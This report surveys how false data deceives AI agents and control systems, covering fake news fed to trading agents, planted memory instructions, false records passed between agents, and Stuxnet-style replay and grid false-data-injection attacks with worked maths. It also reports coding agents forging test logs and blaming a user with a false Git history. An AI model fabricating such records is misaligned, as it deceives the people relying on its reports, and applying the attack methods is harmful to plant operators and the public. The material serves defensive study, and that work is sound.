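Some programs may have read the tweet and sold shares, or people may have sold first and programs that follow price movements may have joined in. The tweet would have directly misled only the programs that read it, since those following prices were reacting to real trades. Another trader, Dennis Dick, told Carrier Management (2013) that high-frequency traders cancel their orders after "even one little tweet". With fewer buyers, even modest selling can move prices a long way. International Business Times called algorithmic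 trading only "one possible explanation", and it is unclear from reports at the time how much each of these factors contributed.

### False news and prices for trading agents

Some investors now let language-model agents trade for them. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) used a backtest, a simulation that replays past market prices, to test how such agents handle false data. The backtest covered about 100 large US shares, in technology and other sectors, over one October, and each agent started with $5,000. The "adaptive" agent chose its own tools and steps, while the "procedural" agent always worked through the same stages of analysis, decision and order.

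| Data the agent received | Adaptive agent's return | Procedural agent's return |
|---|---|---|
| Normal data | 7.8% | 0.9% |
| Normal data plus genuine news | 11.6% | Not reported |
| Fake news | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| False trades added to its records | 1.9% | −0.2% |
| False report of its current holdings | 9.8% | −61.0% |

The largest loss came from false holdings. The procedural agent's feed always showed a holding in a stock, so the agent kept selling it. The simulation allowed short selling, in which a trader sells borrowed shares and must buy them back later. The market rose, and the agent ended the month with $1,929. The adaptive agent's feed showed no holding in a stock, so the agent kept buying it. That stock happened to rise, so the false data increased the agent's profit but left it with a much riskier portfolio.

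Yan and colleagues also gave the adaptive agent false prices for Microsoft and Apple, about 60% below the real ones. The agent took this for a bargain and spent 78% of its cash on the two shares. The next day, the feed returned to normal prices and the agent sold everything to lock in its gains, although the shares had never crashed. A day later, it wrongly concluded that it still owned nine Apple shares. The attacker controlled the agent's news tools as well as its price feed, so comparing the two would not have revealed that the prices were false.

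These returns are rough evidence because they cover one month, ignore trading costs and appear to come from single runs. The procedural agent did better with fake news than with normal data, which suggests that chance or another difference between the runs affected the results.

In a larger test, Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, measured decisions instead of profits. They collected about 10,000 decisions on 15 US shares, mostly from a simple agent running on GPT-4o-mini. The attacker could only post text in public. Fabricated news changed the agent's trade 62% of the time, compared with 14% for planted instructions. Two fake reports of about 30 words each worked on all 15 shares.

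The wording of a false report mattered more than its claim. When Wang and Saxena removed a named source or a "BREAKING" label from a report that had always misled the agent, the report failed every time, even though the claim was the same. Larger models resisted some kinds of manipulation, but false factual claims still misled GPT-4o 93% of the time, and GPT-5 did no better. The agent made each decision in a single step and couldn't look anything up, so the study shows what happens when a developer builds in no cross-check.

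Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 published designs for trading agents in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) and found none that both tracked where news came from and compared it with another source. They also tested three newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, and all three sold their whole holding after one fake headline. In a simulated market with 400 agents that behaved this way, the headline caused a crash in every run. The simulation assumes that the agents all read the headline and sell at nearly the same time, which is more likely if they share a news feed and a model.

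Other studies found smaller effects. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, cites one in which altering a single day's headlines cut annual returns by 3.67 percentage points on average and by as much as 17.70. In another, 26.7% of fake news items changed a trade.

### Do agents check a suspicious result?

Agents notice an error message much more reliably than a wrong value. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested six models on 24 tasks and made one tool call go wrong in each faulty run. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of runs where the call had worked, so some of the reports in that 58.8% were probably false alarms. Reasoning models noticed problems less often than ordinary models from the same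 families.

In *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 167 cases from a company's e-commerce workflows and replaced one earlier tool result in each with a plausible false one. In their example, the false result labels a person who mainly watches local football as interested in blockchain. An agent could easily check the result, because repeating the original call would return the correct value. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, completed 72% to 83% of the tasks with correct data but only 28% to 40% with the false value.

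The models noticed something wrong in 21% to 34% of runs and repeated the call in roughly 9%. They succeeded 65.5% of the time when they noticed a problem and repeated the call, compared with 38.7% when they noticed a problem but did not repeat the call. Some agents went on to make other mistakes even when the correct value was available.

A lack of knowledge does not fully explain why models rely on false tool results. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models plausible false results from three kinds of tool. They also measured how each model did on questions it had answered correctly without the tool.

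| Tool | Gave the false answer | Gave it despite knowing the right one |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Another language model summarising documents | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Program that runs calculations | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Trusting a search result over memory is often sensible because facts change, but that does not explain errors about settled history. All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer after a false search result. Some agents flagged a result as doubtful in their written reasoning, and even stated the correct answer, then gave the user the false one without a warning.

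Dip and colleagues found that agents gave far fewer wrong counts when they were warned about a suspect result and allowed not to answer. Seven open-weight models gave wrong counts in 74.0% of runs in which the API failed silently, for example by ignoring a filter or capping a total. Three GPT-5.6 models did little better, at 70.2%. Warning the open-weight models that a result had failed a consistency check reduced their rate only to 70.1%. When the prompt also allowed them to say that the count could not be determined, the rate fell to 18.2%. The agents had apparently processed the warning but still gave a number because the task called for one.

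General instructions to check have had mixed results. Yang and colleagues found that such instructions reduced reliance on false results from all three tools, but Kraishan found that a one-line reminder made no clear difference to the two models tested. Making the check compulsory may work better. In *When Tools Lie* (2026), mathematical agents recovered to 100% accuracy when they had to review their work and to 80% when the review was optional.

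A check also needs a source that doesn't contain the same error. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) tested agents on data analysis tasks and altered what the tools returned, but not the underlying tables. With Claude Haiku 4.5, doing the task twice and keeping the second answer raised success from 89% to 100%, because only the first altered result was false. In a separate test, agents that tried again were right 48 times out of 48 when the new evidence was clean and never when it was fully corrupted. Trying again wouldn't help the purchasing agent, because the stock API would still return 20.

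### Poisoned feedback

False values can also accumulate in the statistics that a system uses to improve itself. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a coding agent that chooses Python libraries (packages of ready-made code) by how often they have worked before. An attacker sends false reports that a secure library has failed and that a malicious one has succeeded, so the agent recommends the malicious library to other users.

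Suppose the secure library worked in 980 of 1,000 real uses, a success rate of 98%. If the attacker adds 500 false failures, the rate drops to 980 ÷ 1,500, or about 65%. A malicious library with 500 false successes and no failures has a rate of 100%, so an agent that compares only the rates will choose it. Each false report is correctly formatted and describes an ordinary event, so only a pattern across reports can show that they are false, for example if one account sent most of the failures. An attacker could hide that pattern by using many accounts.

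The attack works only if the attacker can submit or alter reports and the agent acts on the totals without considering who sent them. The effect could outlast the false reports because a malicious library can do its advertised job while stealing data. Every developer who follows the agent's advice would then add a genuine success to the library's record.

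## How does a false record pass from one agent to another?

An agent that acts on a false record may never have seen the original. When several agents share a job, one of them often reads only another's summary. Suppose a stranger uses the web shop's contact form to claim that the shop's payment provider has moved to a new web address. The claim might travel like this:

| Record | Wording | Apparent source |
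|---|---|---|
| Contact form | I think your payment provider has moved to a new address | An unknown visitor |
| Support agent's daily summary | A visitor reports that the payment provider has moved | A visitor, through the support agent |
| Ticket for the operations agent | Payment provider has moved; update the address | The support agent |
| Change log after the update | Updated the address after the provider's move | The company's own records |

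The claim gained credibility at each step without any new evidence. The support agent only left out "a visitor reports" when it wrote the ticket, so the operations agent can no longer tell that a stranger made the claim. In Choi and colleagues' notation, the claim moved from U, the text that strangers may have written, to T, the data an agent trusts. A guardrail that scanned the ticket would find a routine request from a colleague. Sentry's AI assistant made Tenet's false fix more credible in the same way, by passing it to a coding agent as its own conclusion.

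Agents may also trust each other too readily. In *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), every model tested carried out malicious commands from another agent, even when it had refused the same commands from a human user.

### How a claim loses its source

An agent with long-term memory usually stores short notes rather than whole conversations. A language model picks out what seems worth remembering and writes the notes. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies how this rewriting affects the record of where a claim came from. One of its examples is the note "The user lives in Seattle", which can be identical whether the claim came from the user or from somebody else's report. The agent may update the user's profile if the user said so, but should ask first if somebody else did.

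The team built 350 pairs of conversations. Both conversations in a pair contained the same claim, but in one it came from the user and in the other from a source that could not authorise the later action, such as a tool's output or the assistant's own suggestion. Seven models each turned the conversations into notes using seven sets of instructions, most adapted from existing memory systems.

In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least one claim ended up with more authority than its source allowed. A combination counted even if this happened in only one of 350 cases, so the averages give a better sense of how common the problem is.

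| What happened to claims from sources that could not authorise the action | Share |
|---|---|
| The model did not store the claim | 74.0% |
| The model stored it with too much authority | 17.8% |
| The model stored it with its limits intact | 8.2% |

The models stored only 26% of these claims, but gave too much authority to about two thirds of those (17.8 ÷ 26.0 = 68%). GPT-5.5's low overall rate of 5.2% reflects how few claims it stored (11.2%), and it gave too much authority to nearly half of those. When the instructions required the models to store the claim, the average overall rate rose to 55.8%. Also telling them to preserve the source reduced it to 9.9%.

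Zhan and colleagues then gave agents notes with no stated source and a task that depended on them. The agents took the action in 50.3% of cases when it was forbidden and in 49.4% when the user had authorised it. The rates are nearly equal because the agents could not tell from the notes whether the action was authorised. Mentioning the source in the note's wording reduced forbidden actions only to 40.5%, whereas a separate label stating the claim's authority reduced them to 5.8%.

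The experiment covered one agent's memory, not a handover between agents, and it did not require the claims to be false. But a second agent reading the same notes would have no more information than the first, and usually less, because it did not take part in the conversation.

### Errors that return in later sessions

A false statement in a conversation normally stops mattering when the conversation ends. But if an agent saves it in shared memory, a ticket or a handover note, other agents can find it weeks later.

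Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, trace a hypothetical case through five steps:

1. An agent reads a web page that contains a planted instruction.
2. The page is so long that the agent has to condense its earlier conversation, and the summary drops one of the user's restrictions.
3. The agent saves some of the page's content to memory.
4. In a later session, it retrieves that content and takes a prohibited action.
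5. The operator restores the files, but the model's server still holds temporary data from the session.

Nobody has tested the whole chain in one benchmark, but researchers have demonstrated parts of it. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which a web agent read one manipulated product page, saved the planted instructions and later recalled them on other websites, bypassing permission checks. In another study they cite, temporary data left over from an abandoned line of work changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the text was no longer in the model's input.

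Tickets could be an especially persuasive form of memory, though there appears to be no published experiment on them. Suppose an operations agent accepts a false diagnosis, makes the recommended change and marks the ticket resolved. An agent investigating a similar fault next month may search old tickets and find what looks like a successful fix. If it copies the diagnosis into a new ticket, a third agent will find two records that seem to confirm each other.

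This copying also makes a false record harder to clean up, because deleting the original note does not remove the tickets, summaries and settings that agents have already based on it. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026), a survey, notes that damage is much harder to undo when agents share memory than in a system with one agent.

A note can also become false without anyone tampering with it, because the world changes. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a coding agent that relied on a project notes file that was eight days out of date. The agent did not check the live code, wrongly concluded that the login system was broken, and proposed deleting working code to rebuild it. It later wrote that it would have broken a working production system.

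### Records that agents make up

The same study looked for harm that coding assistants caused during ordinary work, without an attacker. Al Hasan and Biswas classified 53 incidents as fabrication, because the agent forged evidence, such as terminal logs or data, to make a task look complete. They classified 86 as deception, because the agent claimed to have done something without any evidence that it had. Some incidents have both labels, so the counts overlap. The labels describe the agents' output and don't imply intent.

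A user reported one of the fabrications in issue #7268 on the public tracker for Claude Code. The user says they told the agent to keep the structure of some data-collection code, but it rewrote the code anyway and the program crashed. According to the report, the agent then explained the crash with a false history of changes in Git, the system that records who changed which code, and later admitted, "I tried to blame the user instead of admitting I broke it."

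The user could compare the agent's account with the real Git history. A second agent that received only the first agent's report couldn't make that comparison, and might "repair" something that was never broken. An invented test log is even riskier, because developers often set up pipelines to release code once the tests pass. A pipeline is vulnerable to this if it accepts an agent's report of the results instead of running the tests itself.

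To find the incidents, the researchers collected 16,586 issues from the public GitHub trackers of 13 coding models and tools. Three language models voted on which issues described safety failures, leaving 789. Three people then reviewed these, removed set-up errors, feature requests and ordinary bugs, and confirmed 547 incidents.

Fabrication appears in 9.7% of the confirmed incidents (53 ÷ 547), which is a share of reported problems and not the rate at which agents fabricate records. Calculating that rate would require the total number of tasks the agents performed, including those that went well, and the number of fabrications that users never noticed. The most convincing fabrications are the least likely to appear on a tracker. The filter selected clear reports at the expense of complete coverage, and many incidents involve Claude Code, partly because it has many users and a busy tracker.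 The count therefore shows that fabrication happens in real use, but not how often, or whether one tool does it more than another. The reports also date from January 2026 or earlier, before the current models.

### Would five agents catch a false record?

Adding reviewers seems an obvious protection. Suppose five agents each have a 0.3 probability of catching a false record, and one catch is enough to stop it. If they succeed or fail independently, the record gets past all of them with probability:

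0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17

Now suppose that all five reviewers read the same summary, which has a 0.7 probability of omitting the detail that would expose the record. If the detail is missing, all five miss the problem, so the record passes with probability 0.7 and five reviewers protect the company no better than one. Adding five more would reduce the probability to about 0.03 if the reviewers erred independently, but it would stay at 0.7 if they all read the same summary.

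Sending one agent back to the source would be more useful. If four agents share the summary and together have a 0.3 chance of catching the problem, and the fifth reads the original with the same chance, the record passes with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If the original makes the problem obvious and the fifth agent has a 0.9 chance of catching it, the probability falls to 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, which is lower than it would be with five independent reviewers who have weak evidence.

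All these figures hold only if somebody listens to the agent that objects. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) tested orchestrators, agents that assign work to others and act on the results. When one agent gave a risky answer and another contradicted it, the orchestrator still acted on the risky answer in 72% of cases on average. The agents' displayed identities, such as a label for the type of model, influenced which one the orchestrator trusted. Hiding the labels helped most consistently. Verifying them made the problem worse because it made the risky agent's label more credible.

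If an orchestrator overruled 72% of objections, five independent reviewers would let the record through with probability 0.17 + 0.83 × 0.72 = 0.77. The 72% comes from a test designed around risky answers and may not apply elsewhere, but the calculation shows that ignoring warnings can cancel the benefit of extra reviewers.

### Does the shape of the team matter?

Two experiments compared chains, flat teams and hierarchies, and their results seem at first to conflict. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) put one faulty agent into each of six existing systems, running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The agent made subtle errors in programming, mathematics, translation or judging texts, and the other agents did not know it was faulty. Of the three structures, hierarchies did best.

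In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) disrupted the messages between agents rather than the agents themselves, using newer models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family. The researchers dropped, delayed, shortened or corrupted messages, or replaced them with old ones, across 100 tasks and almost 16,000 faulty runs. In these tests, hierarchies did as badly as chains, and only the flat design held up.

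| Study | Name of the design | How information flows | Effect of the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Linear | Each agent reports to the next | Performance fell 23.7% |
| | Flat | All agents talk to each other | Performance fell 10.5% |
| | Hierarchical | A higher-level agent compares several agents' answers | Performance fell 5.5% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Sequential | Evidence takes one route to the final agent | About 97% of otherwise successful runs failed |
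| | Hierarchical | A supervisor receives one worker's evidence | About 97% of otherwise successful runs failed |
| | Flat | The worker's evidence also takes a second, direct route | 37% to 62% failed, depending on the model |

The studies contradict each other mostly in the names they give their designs. In both, the best design gave the deciding agent more than one version of the information, and the worst gave it only one. The effect sizes are not comparable, since one study introduced a faulty agent and the other often removed a message. Zhou and colleagues also counted some runs with correct answers as failures because the required evidence was missing.

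The second route helped only if the fault occurred after the routes divided. When Zhou and colleagues corrupted the evidence on its way to the final agent, the flat design succeeded 41 to 42 percentage points more often than the others. When the fault occurred earlier, before the worker's evidence entered both routes, the advantage was less than one percentage point. As in the five-agent calculation, a second route adds little when both routes carry the same bad evidence.

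Some failures were easier to notice than others. In the runs with complete records, no failure caused by a lost final handover was silent, because an agent was waiting for that handover. When part of the content was missing, 76.2% of failures produced no immediate warning. In one run, the verification agent accepted a message without three required pieces of evidence, because the message was still readable.

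In Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues' *AgentCollabBench* (2026), an agent reconciling competing inputs often dropped a requirement that only one of them contained. In their example, one agent specifies a verified software image, another specifies a different one, and the last agent produces a valid deployment file without the verified image. An agent could drop another agent's correct warning in the same way.

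The same researchers planted a false fact with one agent and measured the share of later responses that endorsed or relied on it. The share ranged from 17.7% for GPT-4.1 mini to 40.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. In a separate test, more plausible falsehoods spread further. All four models were small, so stronger ones may do better.

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports a more hopeful result: networks of seven agents could still agree on answers to school-level maths problems when as many as six members were malicious. An honest agent can solve such a problem again for itself, which probably explains much of this resilience, but it cannot work out by reasoning alone whether a payment provider has moved.

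### Which checks helped?

Huang and colleagues tried two remedies. The Challenger adds a line to each agent's profile telling it to question the messages it receives, and the Inspector is an extra agent that reviews and corrects messages. Together they recovered, in the best case, 96.4% of the lost performance in the two most vulnerable systems. However, an inspector can correct faulty code more easily than a false report about something it cannot see.

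Zhou and colleagues tested a check that looked for missing or inconsistent evidence and, if it found any, obtained the evidence again. In a chain where the first handover was corrupted, none of 18 runs succeeded without their combined protections and all 18 succeeded with them. None succeeded when the same corruption also affected the replacement evidence, and forwarding another copy of the corrupted evidence did not help either. In the payment provider example, an agent should therefore look up the address on the provider's own site or in the contract rather than ask the support agent to repeat what it wrote.

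Letting later agents send work back also helps. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test called MAS-FIRE, in which designs with such feedback loops neutralised more than 40% of the faults that made a one-way pipeline collapse. In that test, stronger models were not always more robust. Zhou and colleagues found that switching models rescued only 0.2% to 4.5% of failed runs, while switching to the flat design rescued 19.3% to 27.0%, though they did not test the strongest models.

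### Agents that benefit from false reports

So far, none of the agents passing on false records has had anything to gain. That could change if agents compete for work. *Internet 3.0* (Krishanamachari and Rajesh, 2025) proposes a marketplace where agents use a ranking to choose which other agents to hire. The hiring agent reports how many calls it made to another agent, how many succeeded, and figures for quality, speed, cost and safety. The marketplace combines these reports into the ranking without seeing the work itself.

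Such a ranking is another summary that does not show its sources, and its inputs come from parties with an interest in the outcome. Krishanamachari and Rajesh list four ways an agent can cheat: inflating a partner's successes, hiding its failures, joining a group whose members call each other to create fake demand, and returning under a new name after a penalty.

Exaggerated reports of success can lift a poor agent above a better one, just as false reports lifted the malicious Python library. Unlike the outsider who sent those reports, a partner in the marketplace can make real calls and report trivial tasks as valuable work.

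Each proposed defence covers part of the problem. A digital signature shows which identity signed a report, but not whether the report is true. The hired agent can confirm how many calls it received, which would expose a caller that invents jobs on its own. This would not expose two partners who agree on the number, or a caller that reports the right number of calls but the wrong number of successes. The marketplace could look for tight groups of agents whose calls to each other suddenly surge, and give new identities little influence at first so that agents gain little by changing names.

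It could also audit a random 1% to 5% of the relationships in each reporting period. If it audits 2% and always recognises cheating, the penalty must be more than 50 times what a cheat gains per period (1 ÷ 0.02) to make cheating unprofitable on average. The penalty would need to be larger if audits miss some cheating, and an agent that can easily start again under a new name may avoid it altogether. Krishanamachari and Rajesh tested their ranking only in simulation, where it resisted manipulation by fake identities, so there is no evidence yet of how well it would work against agents that adapt to the audits.

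## How do forged packets and sensor readings deceive control systems?

In a waterworks, factory or power grid, false data can start a pump or open a circuit breaker. The machines there exchange readings and commands continuously, without a person approving each action. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) describes the basic arrangement, a control loop. A sensor measures something physical and sends the value to a controller. The controller compares the value with a target and sends a command to an actuator, such as a valve, switch or motor. The cycle repeats every few milliseconds to every few minutes, depending on the process.

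Suppose a controller keeps the water in a five-metre tank at a depth of three metres by running a pump whenever the level is lower. An attacker freezes the reported level at two metres. The pump keeps running, and if the water rises by 10 cm a minute, the tank overflows after 20 minutes. Normally each new reading helps correct earlier mistakes, but with a frozen reading the controller repeats the same mistake in every cycle. The operators' screen gets its data from the controller, so it also shows two metres. NIST lists inaccurate information sent to operators among the incidents to expect, since an attacker can use it to hide a change or prompt a harmful response.

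### Why older controllers accept commands from anyone

Modbus is an old and still common protocol for messages between industrial devices. A command contains a device number, an operation code and data, such as a new pump speed, but nothing that proves who sent it. Tofino Security, a vendor of protective equipment, notes that any device with a network connection to a Modbus controller can potentially change its values. Many controllers will also accept a reset or a new program.

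This was less risky when engineers designed such protocols, because early control systems were isolated and ran on specialised equipment, so outsiders could not easily send commands. Companies have since connected many of these systems to office networks and remote-access links, often without replacing the protocols.

An attacker on the tank's network could forge a command to start the pump, or change a sensor reading from 4.5 metres to 2 metres before it reaches the controller. They could also record the sensor's packets during normal operation and replay them while the tank overflows. Replayed readings look convincing because they include the real sensor's small fluctuations, which invented readings might lack.

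Authenticated protocols let a device check who sent a message and whether anyone changed it on the way. The Modbus Organization's *Modbus Security* (2018) announced a version of Modbus for ordinary computer networks that wraps each message in TLS, the protection web browsers use. Modbus has no standard security mechanism on the serial cables that many plants still use, according to *Modbus Serial Link Communication Security Protocol Reference Specification and implementation guide* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

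Most of the obstacles to adopting secure protocols are practical. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* summarises guidance that the US cybersecurity agency CISA released in February 2026 after interviewing plant operators. Upgrading a component for secure communication can cost as much as the component did. Some electrical protection messages must arrive within 3 milliseconds, and operators doubted that older devices could process a signature in time. They also worried that an expired certificate would make a device drop a critical safety message. Keeping the old devices and putting a gateway in front of them is cheaper, but traffic behind the gateway stays unprotected.

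### The 21-second loop in Stuxnet

Authentication does not help when the false readings come from the plant's own controller. This happened with Stuxnet, malware that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) combines an analysis of the code with a study of the plant's equipment.

Natanz enriched uranium gas in thousands of fragile centrifuges. When one began to fail, valves cut it off from the rest. If the gas pressure then rose too high, exhaust valves released some of the gas. An early version of Stuxnet, submitted to a virus-scanning website in 2007, infected the Siemens controllers that ran this protection system and placed its code between the sensors and the legitimate control program.

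When the attack began, the malware recorded 21 seconds of sensor values and replayed them in a loop. It then closed valves so that gas could enter the centrifuges but not leave, and the pressure rose. The legitimate program kept running on the recorded values, but its commands no longer reached the valves. Control-room screens and automatic alarms received the same recording, which suggested normal operation.

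The loop of replayed readings could not affect the exhaust valves, because each had a separate small controller with its own pressure sensor. Langner concludes, with some uncertainty, that the malware changed the calibration of those sensors so that any pressure registered as normal. The attack therefore probably combined replayed readings with altered ones.

A later version of Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, raised the centrifuges' speed from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions a minute for 15 minutes. About a month later, it slowed them almost to a stop and sped them up again. It suspended the controller's legitimate program, so the controller's memory kept the last speeds from before the attack, and any screen that read them would have shown a normal value. This version did not replay recorded readings, although many accounts say it did. Staff in the hall could still have heard the change in speed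 if they had taken off their ear protection, because the sound did not pass through the controller.

It is unclear how much damage either version did. Nobody has published how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and Langner notes that the problems inspectors recorded at Natanz in 2009 could in theory have had another cause. He infers from the earlier version's careful pressure monitoring that its makers wanted to wear the rotors out early without causing a sudden, suspicious wave of failures. The code does show how the recording worked and what it was for.

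### A secret signal that exposes a recording

A recording of sensor readings cannot reflect commands sent after the attacker made it. Engineers can check for a replayed recording by having the controller add small random changes to its commands and seeing whether the readings reflect them, a technique called dynamic watermarking.

In the tank, the controller might vary the pump's rate so that the water should rise 3 mm more than usual in the first minute, 2 mm less in the second and 1 mm more in the third. A monitoring program that knows these changes calculates:

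difference = reported level − level expected after the secret change

With genuine readings, the difference is only sensor noise. With a recording of steady water, the differences are about −3, +2 and −1 mm, which are the secret changes with their signs reversed. Noise could produce any one of these values, but it will not keep matching the secret signal over many cycles. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) describes this match as a correlation between the signal and the difference, which a standard statistical test can detect.

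The method works only while the signal stays secret, because an attacker who knows the signal could add the expected response to the false readings. The monitoring program also has to run on a machine the attacker does not control, because malware inside the controller, as in Stuxnet, could switch off the alarm.

*Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (2026) tested a secret signal on a camera-guided robot arm that works near people. In each of 30 episodes, the researchers replaced the live video with a recording. With the signal, the detector caught the replay in 29 episodes, after a median of 1.23 seconds, while the same detector caught none without it. Thirty episodes are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely, but the difference is large. Whether 1.23 seconds is soon enough depends on how fast the arm moves and how close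 the nearest person is.

To detect a replay this way, the controller deliberately adds a signal that disturbs its own process. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) points out that this inevitably affects the system's performance. A stronger signal makes a replay easier to detect but pushes the process further from its target. For machine tools, *DynaMark* (2025) measures this loss as deviation from the intended path, so a manufacturer would give up some precision on every part to protect against an attack that may never happen.

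### False readings that agree with one another

Power grids have far more meters than a water tank, which gives operators another way to catch a false reading. The meters' readings must be consistent with each other and with the wiring of the grid. A control centre therefore uses state estimation, which calculates the state of the grid that best fits all the readings, and treats a poor fit as a sign of bad data. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that an attacker can change readings without making the fit worse.

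In the simplified model that they used, the readings are:

z = Hx + e

Here x is the list of unknown quantities that describe the grid, z is the list of meter readings and e is the meters' errors. H is a table of numbers, determined by the layout and electrical properties of the lines, that gives the reading each meter should show for any x. If all the meters are equally accurate, the best-fitting estimate is:

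x_est = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀz

The program uses the model to calculate the readings this estimate implies, then subtracts them from the readings it received to get the residual, z − Hx_est. If the residual's length exceeds a set limit, the program reports bad data.

Now the attacker adds a list of false amounts, a, to the readings. They choose an error c that they want in the estimate and set a = Hc. The new estimate is:

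(HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ(z + Hc) = x_est + c

The new residual is:

(z + Hc) − H(x_est + c) = z − Hx_est

The false amounts added to the meter readings equal the differences the meters would have shown if the grid had really changed by c. They fit the model perfectly, so the estimate moves by exactly c and the residual stays the same.

For example, a grid might have two unknowns, x₁ and x₂, and three meters. The first meter measures x₁, the second measures x₂, and the third measures the power on a line between them, which depends on x₁ − x₂. The rows of H are therefore (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1). Suppose the true value of x₁ is 1.0, that of x₂ is 0.4, and the meters have no errors. To raise the estimate of x₁ by 0.5, the attacker uses c = (0.5, 0), which gives a = (0.5, 0, 0.5).

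| Readings | Meter 1 | Meter 2 | Meter 3 | Estimate of x₁ and x₂ | Length of residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 and 0.4 | 0 |
| Meters 1 and 3 raised by 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.5 and 0.4 | 0 |
| Only meter 1 raised by 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.33 and 0.57 | 0.29 |

Changing one meter makes the three readings inconsistent, and the program spreads the mismatch across them as errors of about 0.17 each. If the limit is 0.1, the program reports bad data. The coordinated attack keeps the readings consistent, so the program does not detect it. If the line can safely carry 1.0, operators see a false overload and may cut power to relieve it. The same method could hide a real overload.

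### What the attacker must know and control

The attacker needs to know H, which depends on the grid's layout. In a longer 2011 version of the paper, Liu and colleagues explain that this layout changes often, because of daily maintenance and unexpected failures, and that normally only the control centre has the current version. The attacker also has to falsify readings from the right meters, either by tampering with the meters, many of which are in guarded substations, or by altering the readings before the estimation program runs.

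An invisible attack always exists if the attacker controls more meters than the total number of meters minus the number of unknowns. In the example, 3 − 2 = 1, so any two meters are enough. In a large grid, an attacker who can choose which meters to control needs far fewer. On a standard test grid with 300 buses (connection points), Liu and colleagues usually needed to change only 10 of the 1,122 meters to put a chosen error into one unknown.

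The simplified model also limits the attack, because real grids do not behave exactly linearly. In a large grid, the linear approximation may be poor enough to weaken the attack's effect. An experienced operator might also notice that the estimate makes no sense. Later studies often assume a better-informed attacker. The attacker in *ROAM* (2026) can read all the relevant measurements as they arrive and must also obtain the detector's settings.

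One defense is to secure a chosen set of meters so that nobody can change their readings. If those readings are enough to calculate every unknown, the attack is impossible because any nonzero c would have to change at least one of them. In the example, protecting meters 1 and 2 is enough, but protecting only meter 1 still allows the attack (0, 0.5, −0.5). The defender must protect at least as many meters as there are unknowns, or roughly 300 in the larger test grid. That is far fewer than all 1,122 meters but many more than the 10 an attacker may need.

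Operators can also change H so that the attacker's copy is out of date, a technique called moving-target defence. Some equipment can do this by adjusting the electrical properties of a line. If the line in the example carries 20% more power than the attacker expects for the same difference between x₁ and x₂, its row in H becomes (1.2, −1.2). The attack (0.5, 0, 0.5) then leaves a residual of about 0.05, which is easy to miss among ordinary meter errors, so small adjustments may not help much.

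### A language-model agent and its safety check

Researchers have proposed agents that recommend actions on a grid, with a separate safety program that tests each action in a simulation before it takes effect. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) examines what happens when the agent and the safety program rely on the same false readings.

The study simulated a local grid with 26 solar installations. Too much solar power raises the voltage, so the operator sometimes limits how much each installation can supply. The agent receives requests to relax those limits and must refuse any that would push the voltage above 105% of its normal value. For example, if the voltage is 104.2% and a request would add 1.2 points, the agent should refuse because the total would be 105.4%. But if false readings lower the voltage estimate to 103.5%, the check calculates a total of 104.7% and approves the request.

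The simulated attacker controlled the data that the solar installations sent through their vendors' online services. Xia cites a 2025 study that found 46 vulnerabilities in the inverters and online platforms of three major solar vendors, so this kind of access is plausible. Few other meters measured the same points, so the estimate followed the false data closely and the bad-data tests hardly reacted.

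| Safety check | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests rejected without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation plus bad-data tests | 95% | 3% |
| The same, with a safety margin of 0.5% | 71% | 51% |
| The same, with a safety margin of 1% | 22% | 100% |
| The same, after asking the solar installations again | 94% | 3% |
| The same, plus independent meters and a small trial step | 3.1% | 22% |

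The last check takes readings from four selected utility electricity meters, which the attacker did not control, and adds the voltage rise that the simulation predicts. If the total exceeds the limit at any of the four, the check refuses the request. When Xia instead fed the same readings into the state estimation program, they only diluted the false data. With both methods set to a similar rate of false rejections, this alternative approved 32% of unsafe requests, compared with 8% when the independent readings could override the estimate.

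The 3.1% figure does not hold against an attacker who studies the check. The simulation still took each installation's current output from the false data. An attacker could therefore make a large increase look small by reporting that an installation was already near its maximum, and 87% of unsafe requests got through. Xia blocked this attack by calculating the increase from the limits the operator had set, but the best remaining attack succeeded 20% of the time.

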